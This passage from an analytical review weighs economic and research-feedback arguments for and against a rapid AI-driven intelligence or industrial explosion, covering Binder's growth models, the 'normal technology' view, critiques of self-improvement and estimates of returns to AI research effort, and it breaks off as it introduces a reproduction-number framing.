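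Getting started would take longer because the United States makes too little of what an automated economy needs. Machinery is about 1 per cent of its output today and would be 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix. The second part of the series models this shift and finds that energy production, which Binder treats as the best measure of the economy's overall size, would take about four to five years to double and about half as long to double again.

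Some of Binder's assumptions make the estimated doubling time too long. Modern factories use expensive machinery to save on wages, which makes less sense when robots provide cheap labour. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could then be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment. If factories use the existing or older methods best suited to cheap labour, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

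Binder and Forethought both estimate roughly a year, but their estimates aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the comparison between factories' output and their equipment, and Davidson commented on Binder's series. Both estimates also begin after robots have learned to do all the work. A forum repost of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, included a note with the objection that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. The objection is right, and Binder makes a similar point in the series, where predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen.

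Automation might not have to be complete for production to grow many times over. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers could move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That assumes people can learn the remaining tasks and are willing to do them. If those tasks need rare skills, the shortage would come much sooner.

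### Materials and energy

Rapid growth would use up the best mines first. Copper is the metal most at risk. Miners now work ore that is about 0.5 per cent copper, and by the time the economy had grown tenfold it would be about 0.15 per cent. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium is very abundant and can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier. Mining is also only about 1 per cent of the fast-growing economy's output, so it could become several times more expensive without affecting total output much. According to Binder's series, poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

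Energy is a bigger problem. Building an economy four times as large as today's would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on nuclear or solar power instead, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.79 a year to 0.50 or 0.45, a doubling time of around a year and a half. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage. In the comments on the series, a reader objected that this isn't enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. A mainly solar economy would therefore grow more slowly than that figure, unless storage became cheaper.

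In the long run, energy might stop being the main constraint. A solar farm today takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it, largely because its panels have to last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, it would be better to build flimsy panels and replace them. The fourth part of the series describes a solar grid designed to last for one year, with storage and long power lines. It could generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Including the energy needed to build the factories, the grid could double in about two weeks. Some of its parts, such as a newer type of solar cell, aren't yet used on a large scale. Binder warns that robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels and might hold growth back more.

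### Construction time and chips

A half-built factory ties up materials and produces nothing, and the loss is greater the faster everything else is growing. If buildings took two years to become productive after their materials were ready, Binder's doubling time would rise from 11 months to about 17. Binder expects much shorter delays. Tesla built its factory in Shanghai in 168 days, and robot crews working day and night might finish most factories in three to six months, although one to two years is normal now.

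Chip factories may be an exception, and they are the most important case for superintelligence. A commenter on Binder's series suggested that advanced chips could limit growth because they are very complex to make and production is slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the economy's equipment to be the bottleneck, and that producers could make up for long delays by starting more factories at once. But Binder had not investigated chips in detail and accepted that the tables might not show a bottleneck inside a broader industry. Another commenter noted that production of older kinds of chips may be much easier to expand than production of the most advanced ones.

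Factory robots could perhaps run on older chips, but the leading AI models need very large numbers of advanced ones. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up only 0.5 per cent of output, compared with about 20 per cent for construction. Output of steel and machinery could therefore double every year while the supply of AI chips grew more slowly. An industrial explosion would have to include the AI chip supply chain to contribute much to superintelligence, and Binder's calculation examines that supply chain least.

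### Regulation and demand

Governments could also try to prevent an industrial explosion, but Binder expects regulation to slow it down, not stop it. A US state that banned the robots would lose the factories to its neighbours, and a country that banned them would fall behind its rivals. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from going ahead. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* summarises Binder's result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. The estimate of four to eight months is less robust, because it depends on AI removing all delays caused by regulation.

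The argument from competition is weaker for AI chips than for factories in general. Binder says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that print them, and those companies depend on suppliers in a handful of countries. Governments that wanted to slow the growth of computing power would have fewer places to control, at least until other countries built their own supply chains.

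Another objection is that nobody would want so much output. One reader of Binder's series asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Consumers would not need to buy most of it, because the fastest-growing economy mainly makes machinery, metals and buildings for its own expansion. Someone would still have to want that expansion, and Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest because those that didn't would soon be much smaller than their competitors. With a doubling time of one year, a country that starts two years early has four times the production of its rival, and could use it to make weapons. This is a good reason to expect some countries to try to grow this way, but it is less clear that they would use the extra production for AI research.

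### Combining software with everything else

The loops could also reinforce each other. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers improves software by only 0.8 of a doubling. Each round then brings a smaller gain than the one before, and progress fades. Now suppose that the same researchers also improve chips by 0.4 of a doubling. Together the two gains make 1.2 doublings of effective compute, which is more than the one doubling of researchers that produced them. Progress then accelerates, even though neither loop could have accelerated it alone.

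*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research fields. Progress in one field makes researchers in others more productive, and a richer economy can spend more on research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback loop, technological and economic, are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists for a wider audience, adds that AI could raise the production of goods and services as well as speed up technology outside AI.

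In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other fields leads to a singularity, the point where growth becomes infinite, within six years. As in Solomonoff's thought experiment, the infinity shouldn't be taken literally. The more interesting result is how little automation the other fields need. If the model is right, progress could take off well before robots can run whole factories, and a software loop slightly too weak to take off on its own might need only modest help. The date is much less reliable, since it comes from one simple simulation and depends on trends that may not last.

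Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put even less weight on research alone. They ran the research group Epoch AI before starting Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and would benefit if investors shared their view. They expect human-level AI to take about three more decades. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Besiroglu said that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion is like calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines made physical power far more plentiful, but many other changes may have been just as important. A steam engine is of little use without coal mines to fuel it, workshops to repair it and railways to carry the goods it helps make. Similarly, a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers might achieve little without new chips, electricity, laboratories and industries that can use their discoveries. Growth would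 then come mainly from automating work throughout the economy, including research.

Economic theory supports part of this argument. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models, treats it as a robust result that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then reproduce themselves. But an economy could produce a hundred times as much steel and housing without getting closer to superintelligence, and AI research might need only a small share of the world's resources to advance quickly. Broad automation also depends on AI that can do most jobs, and automated research may be the quickest way to develop such AI.

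## The view that automation will remain an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep control of and expect it to spread through the economy much as earlier technologies did. They think its effects would arrive slowly even if the models improved very fast.

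### Why they expect decades

A better AI model changes little until people build products with it, learn to use them and reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat the invention of new methods (such as large language models), the development of products and their adoption as separate stages. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model removes few of those on the later two.

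Proponents of this view use electricity as their main example. Factory owners at first only replaced their steam engines with electric generators, which brought little benefit. The large gains came once they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers, which took about forty years.

Feedback loops can also be slow outside a computer. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more places and collect better data, which improves the software. That loop took more than two decades because each larger trial had to be safe enough for public roads.

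The number of people who use AI is a poor guide to how much it has changed their work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are too old to describe AI use now, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters.

The argument is strong for hospitals, courts and car makers, but weaker for AI research. An AI company can use a new model for research as soon as it finishes training, without waiting for customers or, in most cases, regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improvement might speed up the invention of new methods without limit, but they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely, partly because AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. They point to Johan Chu and James Evans's analysis of more than a billion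 citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. Millions of automated researchers might likewise keep producing variations on the current approach. But a company could order some of them to work on unpopular ideas, which is harder to do with people who have careers to protect.

### Power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, because intelligence isn't a single quantity that anyone can measure across species and machines. They would rather study power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors, although their brains are much the same, because they have better tools and more knowledge. They see AI as another such tool, so the comparison that matters to them is between AI acting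 alone and people using AI.

A person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess, which rewards very fast calculation. They argue that in many other tasks, people with suitable tools are already close to the best anyone could do. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly and repeatedly did better at either task, that would count against their view, but neither prediction is about AI research, the task that matters most for the feedback loop.

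Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on power also leads them to a different view of safety. They expect AI to keep becoming more capable, so they want people to limit what AI systems are allowed to do. A company might give a system access only to the files it needs, monitor its actions and install automatic shut-offs. They expect companies to want such controls because unreliable AI is bad for business. For example, Waymo took a cautious approach and became the leading self-driving car company, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

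That example is less reassuring for automated AI research. Car crashes happen in public, and regulators can take a company's cars off the road. If an AI company gave its systems too much control over research, outsiders might not find out until much later, and competition would push the company to go faster.

### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect adaptation to take decades. Much of their new evidence comes from software engineering, which adopted AI early and has few regulations to slow adoption. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, writing it and delivering it. AI mostly speeds up the writing. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work before AI. If AI did that third instantly,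 the job would still take two-thirds as long, so an engineer would get only 50 per cent more done.

The 2025 essay described AI's effect on real software work as hard to measure but apparently modest. AI now does far more of the coding than it did then. In an online note about Anthropic's measurements of automation, Narayanan writes that AI produces nearly all the code at many companies. But he says that these companies release software only moderately faster and that it isn't clear users are better off.

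Reliability may be part of the reason. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose an AI agent completes 70 per cent of its tasks. A company can safely hand over those tasks if they are always the same ones, but if any task might fail, someone has to check them all.

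Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position most on self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the AI community was nowhere close to achieving it. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody did. By July 2026 this exception had become part of the main argument. Narayanan now says the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, and he describes self-improvement as achievable in the lab. The earlier claim that the field was nowhere close is therefore out of date, at least for the weaker forms of self-improvement. Because the framework might not apply to an intelligence explosion, past technologies also can't settle whether one will happen.

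Narayanan doesn't expect sudden mass unemployment even then. The lecture treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as separate developments, none of which guarantees another. In this view, today's models could transform the economy, but only after a couple of decades of adoption.

The online note goes further on regulation than the 2025 essay, which warned against drastic policies based on fears of superintelligence. Narayanan argues that AI research needs people at enough points to notice problems and keep control, and that full self-improvement could remove them. He therefore thinks regulators should focus more on full self-improvement than on how much computing power a company uses.

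### Is there a "self" in self-improvement?

Some critics think the term "self-improvement" is misleading. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that an AI system needs a signal that identifies which changes are improvements, and that something has to produce that signal. Automatic checks provide it in coding and mathematics, but Salvaggio argues that progress in those fields doesn't show that models can do the other things self-improvement would require, such as finding new directions. Copies of the same model tend to converge on the same ideas.

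El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a stronger version of the objection. People choose the goal, the kinds of changes a system may try and the test for choosing between them. Suppose a program tries a thousand different settings for a training run and keeps the one that scores best. The program has improved the model, but people decided which settings it could vary and what counted as better. El Louadi calls this ordinary optimisation, and the program is very different from the machine that Good imagined.

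Some of El Louadi's evidence is now out of date. In November 2025 El Louadi found no sign of AI accelerating its own progress. A year later, according to Salvaggio, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, mostly because of AI assistance. El Louadi also treats shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a sign of diminishing returns. This was weak evidence even in 2025, because scores can't go above 100 per cent. El Louadi is still right that nobody has demonstrated sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people.

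*What Improves, Who Drives It*, the survey from November 2026, makes the question more precise. It describes each round of improvement like this:

new version = improver (old version, feedback)

The improver is whatever proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. Improvement becomes recursive when the improver gets better and the next round uses the improved version. One can then ask who controls each of these steps, instead of whether the system has a "self".

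Machines already control some of the parts that El Louadi assigns to people. Absolute Zero, a training method in the survey, has a model write its own reasoning problems and check them by running code. R-Zero trains one model to set problems for another. People designed both methods, however. According to the survey, an agent can also get better at its tasks without getting better at improving agents, which supports the sceptics' view. Automatic feedback can also be wrong, and the errors can build up from one round to the next.

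The objection describes current systems fairly well, but the loop can run while people still choose the goals. A company could keep one goal for years, such as matching today's best model with less computing power. People would slow the process only if it often needed new decisions that AI couldn't make well.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions: that AI will soon automate most of its own development, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. A sceptic can reject any one without rejecting the others. Some sceptics think AI can't create a feedback loop by automating its own development, some think it will but that the gains will be modest, and some think the gains will be large but will spread through the world slowly.

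### The claim that the loop can't close

If some part of AI research always needs human judgement, AI can't take over the whole process. The most direct evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), who gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

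The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They spent less than half of their budget for running AI models. When automatic reviews found problems, the agents mostly added caveats and continued with the same approach.

This is good evidence about what those agents lacked, but weak evidence that AI can never automate AI research. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew AI had written them. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the findings tentative, say their well-known views could have influenced the work, and plan to test newer models. Supporters of the software view can reply that developers now know which weaknesses to work on, and that, as Anthropic describes, AI has already gone from writing short pieces of code to editing whole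 files.

The claim would be wrong if an AI system, without human help, chose its own research questions, gave up on approaches that failed and built a better successor that then did the same. A single successor wouldn't be enough, because the system might only have tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked, which Narayanan calls "glorified hyperparameter search". Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, like those in the example of the thousand settings.

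### The claim that the gains will be modest

The essay *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI models will become central to building better models. But it predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition. The last unautomated steps could also hold back the rest, as Kapoor and Narayanan warn, and new ideas may get harder to find.

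Narayanan adds that a large increase in research output may bring little progress. By most measures, science as a whole has slowed even as individual researchers have become more productive. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

The best reply is that AI may take over those steps too. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the effect on progress would be dramatic if all the bottlenecks were easy to overcome. Even a modest speedup would matter, because, as METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes, AI capabilities have grown rapidly over the past five years. If AI made progress 50 per cent faster, ten years of progress at the current rate would take less than seven.

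Refuting this claim would require progress to keep accelerating over several generations of models without a matching increase in chips. One jump in speed wouldn't be enough. METR's estimate for Anthropic could be an early sign of an explosion or a one-time gain from better coding tools.

### The claim that large gains will reach the world slowly

If AI designed a promising cancer drug, doctors would still have to test it on patients. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes faster progress in AI models from their effects on society, and suggests that better models may remove fewer barriers than people assume. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026, describes a scenario in which automated research greatly speeds up AI progress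 but most people hardly notice at first.

Critics object that a slow start is weak evidence about what happens later. *AI is not normal technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

The barriers might also lie partly in the models. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that current systems can't do all office work, because they lack basic abilities to learn. If this is the main problem, automated AI research might solve it. Companies would have to reorganise far less for a system that could learn their habits in a day than they did for electric power, though the system would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

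If whole industries reorganised around a new model within a year or two, and their output rose sharply, this would be strong evidence against slow diffusion. Higher sales of AI products wouldn't be enough, since companies can buy AI long before they learn to use it well.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that some dangerous uses of AI don't have to wait for companies to adapt. For example, a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital's computers without reorganising anything. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to prepare by strengthening the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and are wary of restricting which models companies can release.

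Slow diffusion is also compatible with superintelligence. An AI company could build it in a data centre years before most people's jobs changed much. Someone who believes only that the gains from AI will spread slowly can therefore agree with Eth and Davidson that a software intelligence explosion is possible.

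## Do discoveries get harder faster than AI researchers multiply?

Better AI software gives a company more AI researchers, but each discovery they make leaves fewer easy ones. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty; otherwise it slows down, even though the software keeps improving. Several groups have tried to estimate how the two rates compare, and much of the case for a software intelligence explosion depends on the result.

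### Effort and resistance

Nick Bostrom proposed a simple version of the comparison in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The speed at which a system's intelligence grows depends on the effort that goes into improving it, which Bostrom calls optimisation power, and on how strongly the system resists improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance:

growth in intelligence per year = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

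Suppose the system does nearly all the work of improving itself, so that the effort put into improving it is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system further) stays constant, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

Benthall (2015) objected in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. Suppose recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and a system at level 1 gains one point a year. At level 10, it puts ten times as much effort into improving itself, but improvements are ten times as hard to find, so it still gains one point a year and there is no intelligence explosion.

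Benthall also gave a reason to expect recalcitrance to rise, using prediction as an example. A system can improve how it calculates predictions only until the calculations are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. After that it needs better data, which it has to collect from the outside world. These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far away they are, and a system might improve enormously before reaching them. As Benthall points out, Bostrom's ratio also has no units, so nobody could settle the matter by measuring recalcitrance.

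### The returns to research effort

Recent work replaces intelligence with quantities that are easier to measure. Let A be the quality of AI software, such as the amount of useful work a company can get from a fixed stock of chips. Let E be the amount of research labour. Several researchers use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe innovation in the whole economy:

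dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^m

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent m describes how much extra researchers help. If m is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if m is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^m ÷ A^b

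For example, if b is 1 and software becomes twice as good, the same researchers can improve it only half as fast in percentage terms.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues put this into the equation. Leaving out a constant, the result is:

growth rate = A^m ÷ A^b = A^(m−b)

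The growth rate therefore rises as software improves only if m is greater than b. The ratio r = m/b is the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

Bostrom's and Benthall's examples are special cases of this equation. In Bostrom's, recalcitrance is constant, which means m and b are both 1, so r is 1. In Benthall's, recalcitrance rises, which means m is 1 and b is 2, so r is 0.5. Benthall was right that ideas getting harder to find can prevent an explosion, but only if they get harder fast enough.

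Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If the human workforce grows at a steady rate, software progress settles at the pace where the extra effort just makes up for the extra difficulty. At that pace, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If the workforce doubles every two years and software quality doubles every year, r is 2. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + m − b, which is a different number, although it passes 1 at the same point.)

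### One accelerating case and one fading case

For their main example, Chan and colleagues use m = 1.40 and b = 1.01, which are averages from three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency.

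Suppose instead that m is 0.8 and b is 1.0, so r is 0.8. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.2, or about 0.87, so the next doubling takes about 15 per cent longer.

| Doubling of software quality | Months needed if m = 1.40, b = 1.01 | Months needed if m = 0.8, b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Sixth | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 13.6 |
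| All nine together | 17 | 75 |

Nine doublings make software 512 times as good. In the accelerating case this takes about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start. In the fading case it takes more than six years, and progress slows to less than a third of its original pace.

The 17-month figure is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. If every doubling kept taking 76 per cent as long as the one before, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, so the equation must stop describing reality soon after the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate. This equation eventually gives an infinite result for any r above 1, but a different equation might not. Ord notes that if the speed of progress were proportional to A × log(A), growth would be faster than exponential but never infinite.

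The value of 1.40 for m is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. It comes from estimates in Ho and Whitfill's 2025 article for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They call values of m above 1 unrealistic and trust the ratio r more than either exponent. If m were 1 and r stayed the same, b would be about 0.72, and there would still be an explosion, but a slower one, with progress taking about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

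An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of rapid progress either. Both columns of the table start at today's pace, but a company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers might start much faster. If the pace jumped fivefold on the first day, even the fading case would complete all nine doublings in 15 months.

### What the evidence shows

Ideas get harder to find in most fields. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that maintaining the same rate of progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken substantially more research labour over time.

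This shows that b is above zero in those fields, but it doesn't show that r is below 1 in AI. Better AI software adds AI researchers, whereas a better variety of wheat doesn't add plant scientists, whose numbers grow for other reasons. In AI, r is above 1 only if better software adds researchers fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of discoveries.

Ho and Whitfill tried to find out for three areas of AI. They estimated research effort from the number of papers published each year, and compared its growth with estimates of how quickly better software was reducing the computing power needed for a given result. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90 per cent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval is widest for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, at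 0.38 to 2.71.

The central estimates point towards acceleration, but two of the three intervals include values at which progress would fade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these estimates with other published ones. An earlier estimate by Davidson and Houlden, also for computer vision, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. The lowest central estimate, 0.83, comes from a study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

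The chess result is based on better data than the others. Ratings show how the strength of chess programs changed from year to year, whereas for the other areas Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress and had to assume it was constant. But chess programs do one narrow task, and research on them may run out of ideas sooner than research on general AI.

### Why the estimates could be wrong

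The most serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Researchers had more chips for experiments and could train larger models, and both may have contributed to gains that the estimates attribute to research labour. In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips would stay roughly fixed, so r would be lower than the historical estimates.

Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI data since late 2022 to show how large the effect could be. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency grew about threefold. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software efficiency, which gives an r of about 0.96. If the stock of chips then stops growing, only labour's third of research effort can still increase, so the relevant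 r falls by a factor of three. The same adjustment would reduce even the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

This would rule out an explosion if it were correct. Whether it is correct depends on how easily AI labour can replace computing power in research, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports opposite answers from two versions of its model.

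Some software improvements also work well only on a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train a model with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains when they use little. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version in which a better algorithm helps only if a company has enough chips to take advantage of it. AI researchers could then keep discovering excellent algorithms, but AI would stop improving until more chips arrived. A more hopeful explanation is that developers found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have large computers. If they had expected a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different algorithms.

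Other errors could make the estimates of r too low. Most of the estimates count only progress in a model's initial training and leave out gains from later training and better tools. They may also overstate how fast research effort grew, because AI companies borrow many ideas from universities, where the number of researchers and the supply of chips have probably grown more slowly. If so, each doubling of effort produced more progress than estimated.

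Counting papers can understate or overstate how much research went into improving language models. A count of papers on language processing leaves out computer vision work that helped improve these models, but a count that included all of computer vision would contain many papers that didn't help.

Another limitation of the estimates is that they measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, while the number of AI researchers in the feedback loop depends most directly on how much it takes to run a model. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running models.

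Even a perfect estimate of past returns might not apply to an explosion. Economists have tested Jones's equation mainly on workforces that grow by a few per cent a year, not on ones that grow a hundredfold in a year or two. The equation also has no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, but Ho and Whitfill point out that even brilliant researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish.

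Taken together, the evidence doesn't show whether r is above or below 1. Estimates that count only research labour are mostly above 1, but counting computing power as well can push them below 1. These data therefore don't justify confidence that software alone will cause an explosion, or that it can't.

### A test for partly automated research

So far, the calculations assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues offer a test that can be used earlier. They ask whether AI is already good enough to keep accelerating its own progress with no increase in human researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

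- the returns to research effort
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. To estimate the returns to research effort, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of all research inputs, including chips. Both grew about threefold a year, so the returns are about 1. Judging by past models, an increase of about 15 per cent in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's ECI score by one point.

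Each additional ECI point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. With returns of 1, progress can keep its pace only if research effort also rises by 15 per cent per point. More people or chips normally provide that increase. For acceleration to sustain itself, the better model has to provide it, so each ECI point must raise research effort by more than 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate what AI provides. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching 15 per cent a point would have required about a ninefold gain.

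They conclude that the threshold had not been met, and the true figure is probably below 9 per cent. They think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. Even if staff were four times as productive, total research effort would have grown by less than that, because research also uses chips, which AI doesn't multiply. A July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* argues for an uplift of more than twofold from coding agents. A twofold gain would amount to only about 4 per cent a point.

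But 9 per cent is an average, and the effect of each point is probably growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose productivity rose by only a fifth over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight. Each of those last eight points would then have raised productivity by about 16 per cent, just above the threshold. The average therefore can't show whether the newest models in the comparison had crossed it, and companies have released stronger models since.

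The threshold also depends on the returns to research effort. If they were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, and even the average would exceed it. The two studies measure research effort differently, so combining their numbers gives only a rough estimate, but "not yet" is a much weaker conclusion than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests.

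Passing the test wouldn't guarantee a long explosion. Suppose running an AI system involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced the computing power it needs to zero, the system would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, which makes spurts likely.

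### More researchers and more kinds of work

A larger AI workforce doesn't help much with tasks that AI can't do. Tadepalli therefore divides progress into efficiency, which is how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that humans still have to do limit progress, while rapid improvement in capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

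The ratio for efficiency is 1.07, close to the threshold, because efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the research workforce about 2.4-fold. Unlike most earlier estimates, this one gives most weight to the cost of running models. The ratio for capability appears to be further above the threshold, at 3.45. Tadepalli bases this figure on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people. Each time this length doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

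Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and both ratios were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves mattered more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

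The capability figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the assumptions that 96 test tasks represent AI research and that longer tasks are harder to automate. A quick decision about which idea to pursue may be harder for AI than a week of programming. The simulations also leave out the computing power that experiments need, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both ratios were high.

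### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. The outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to improvements in AI:

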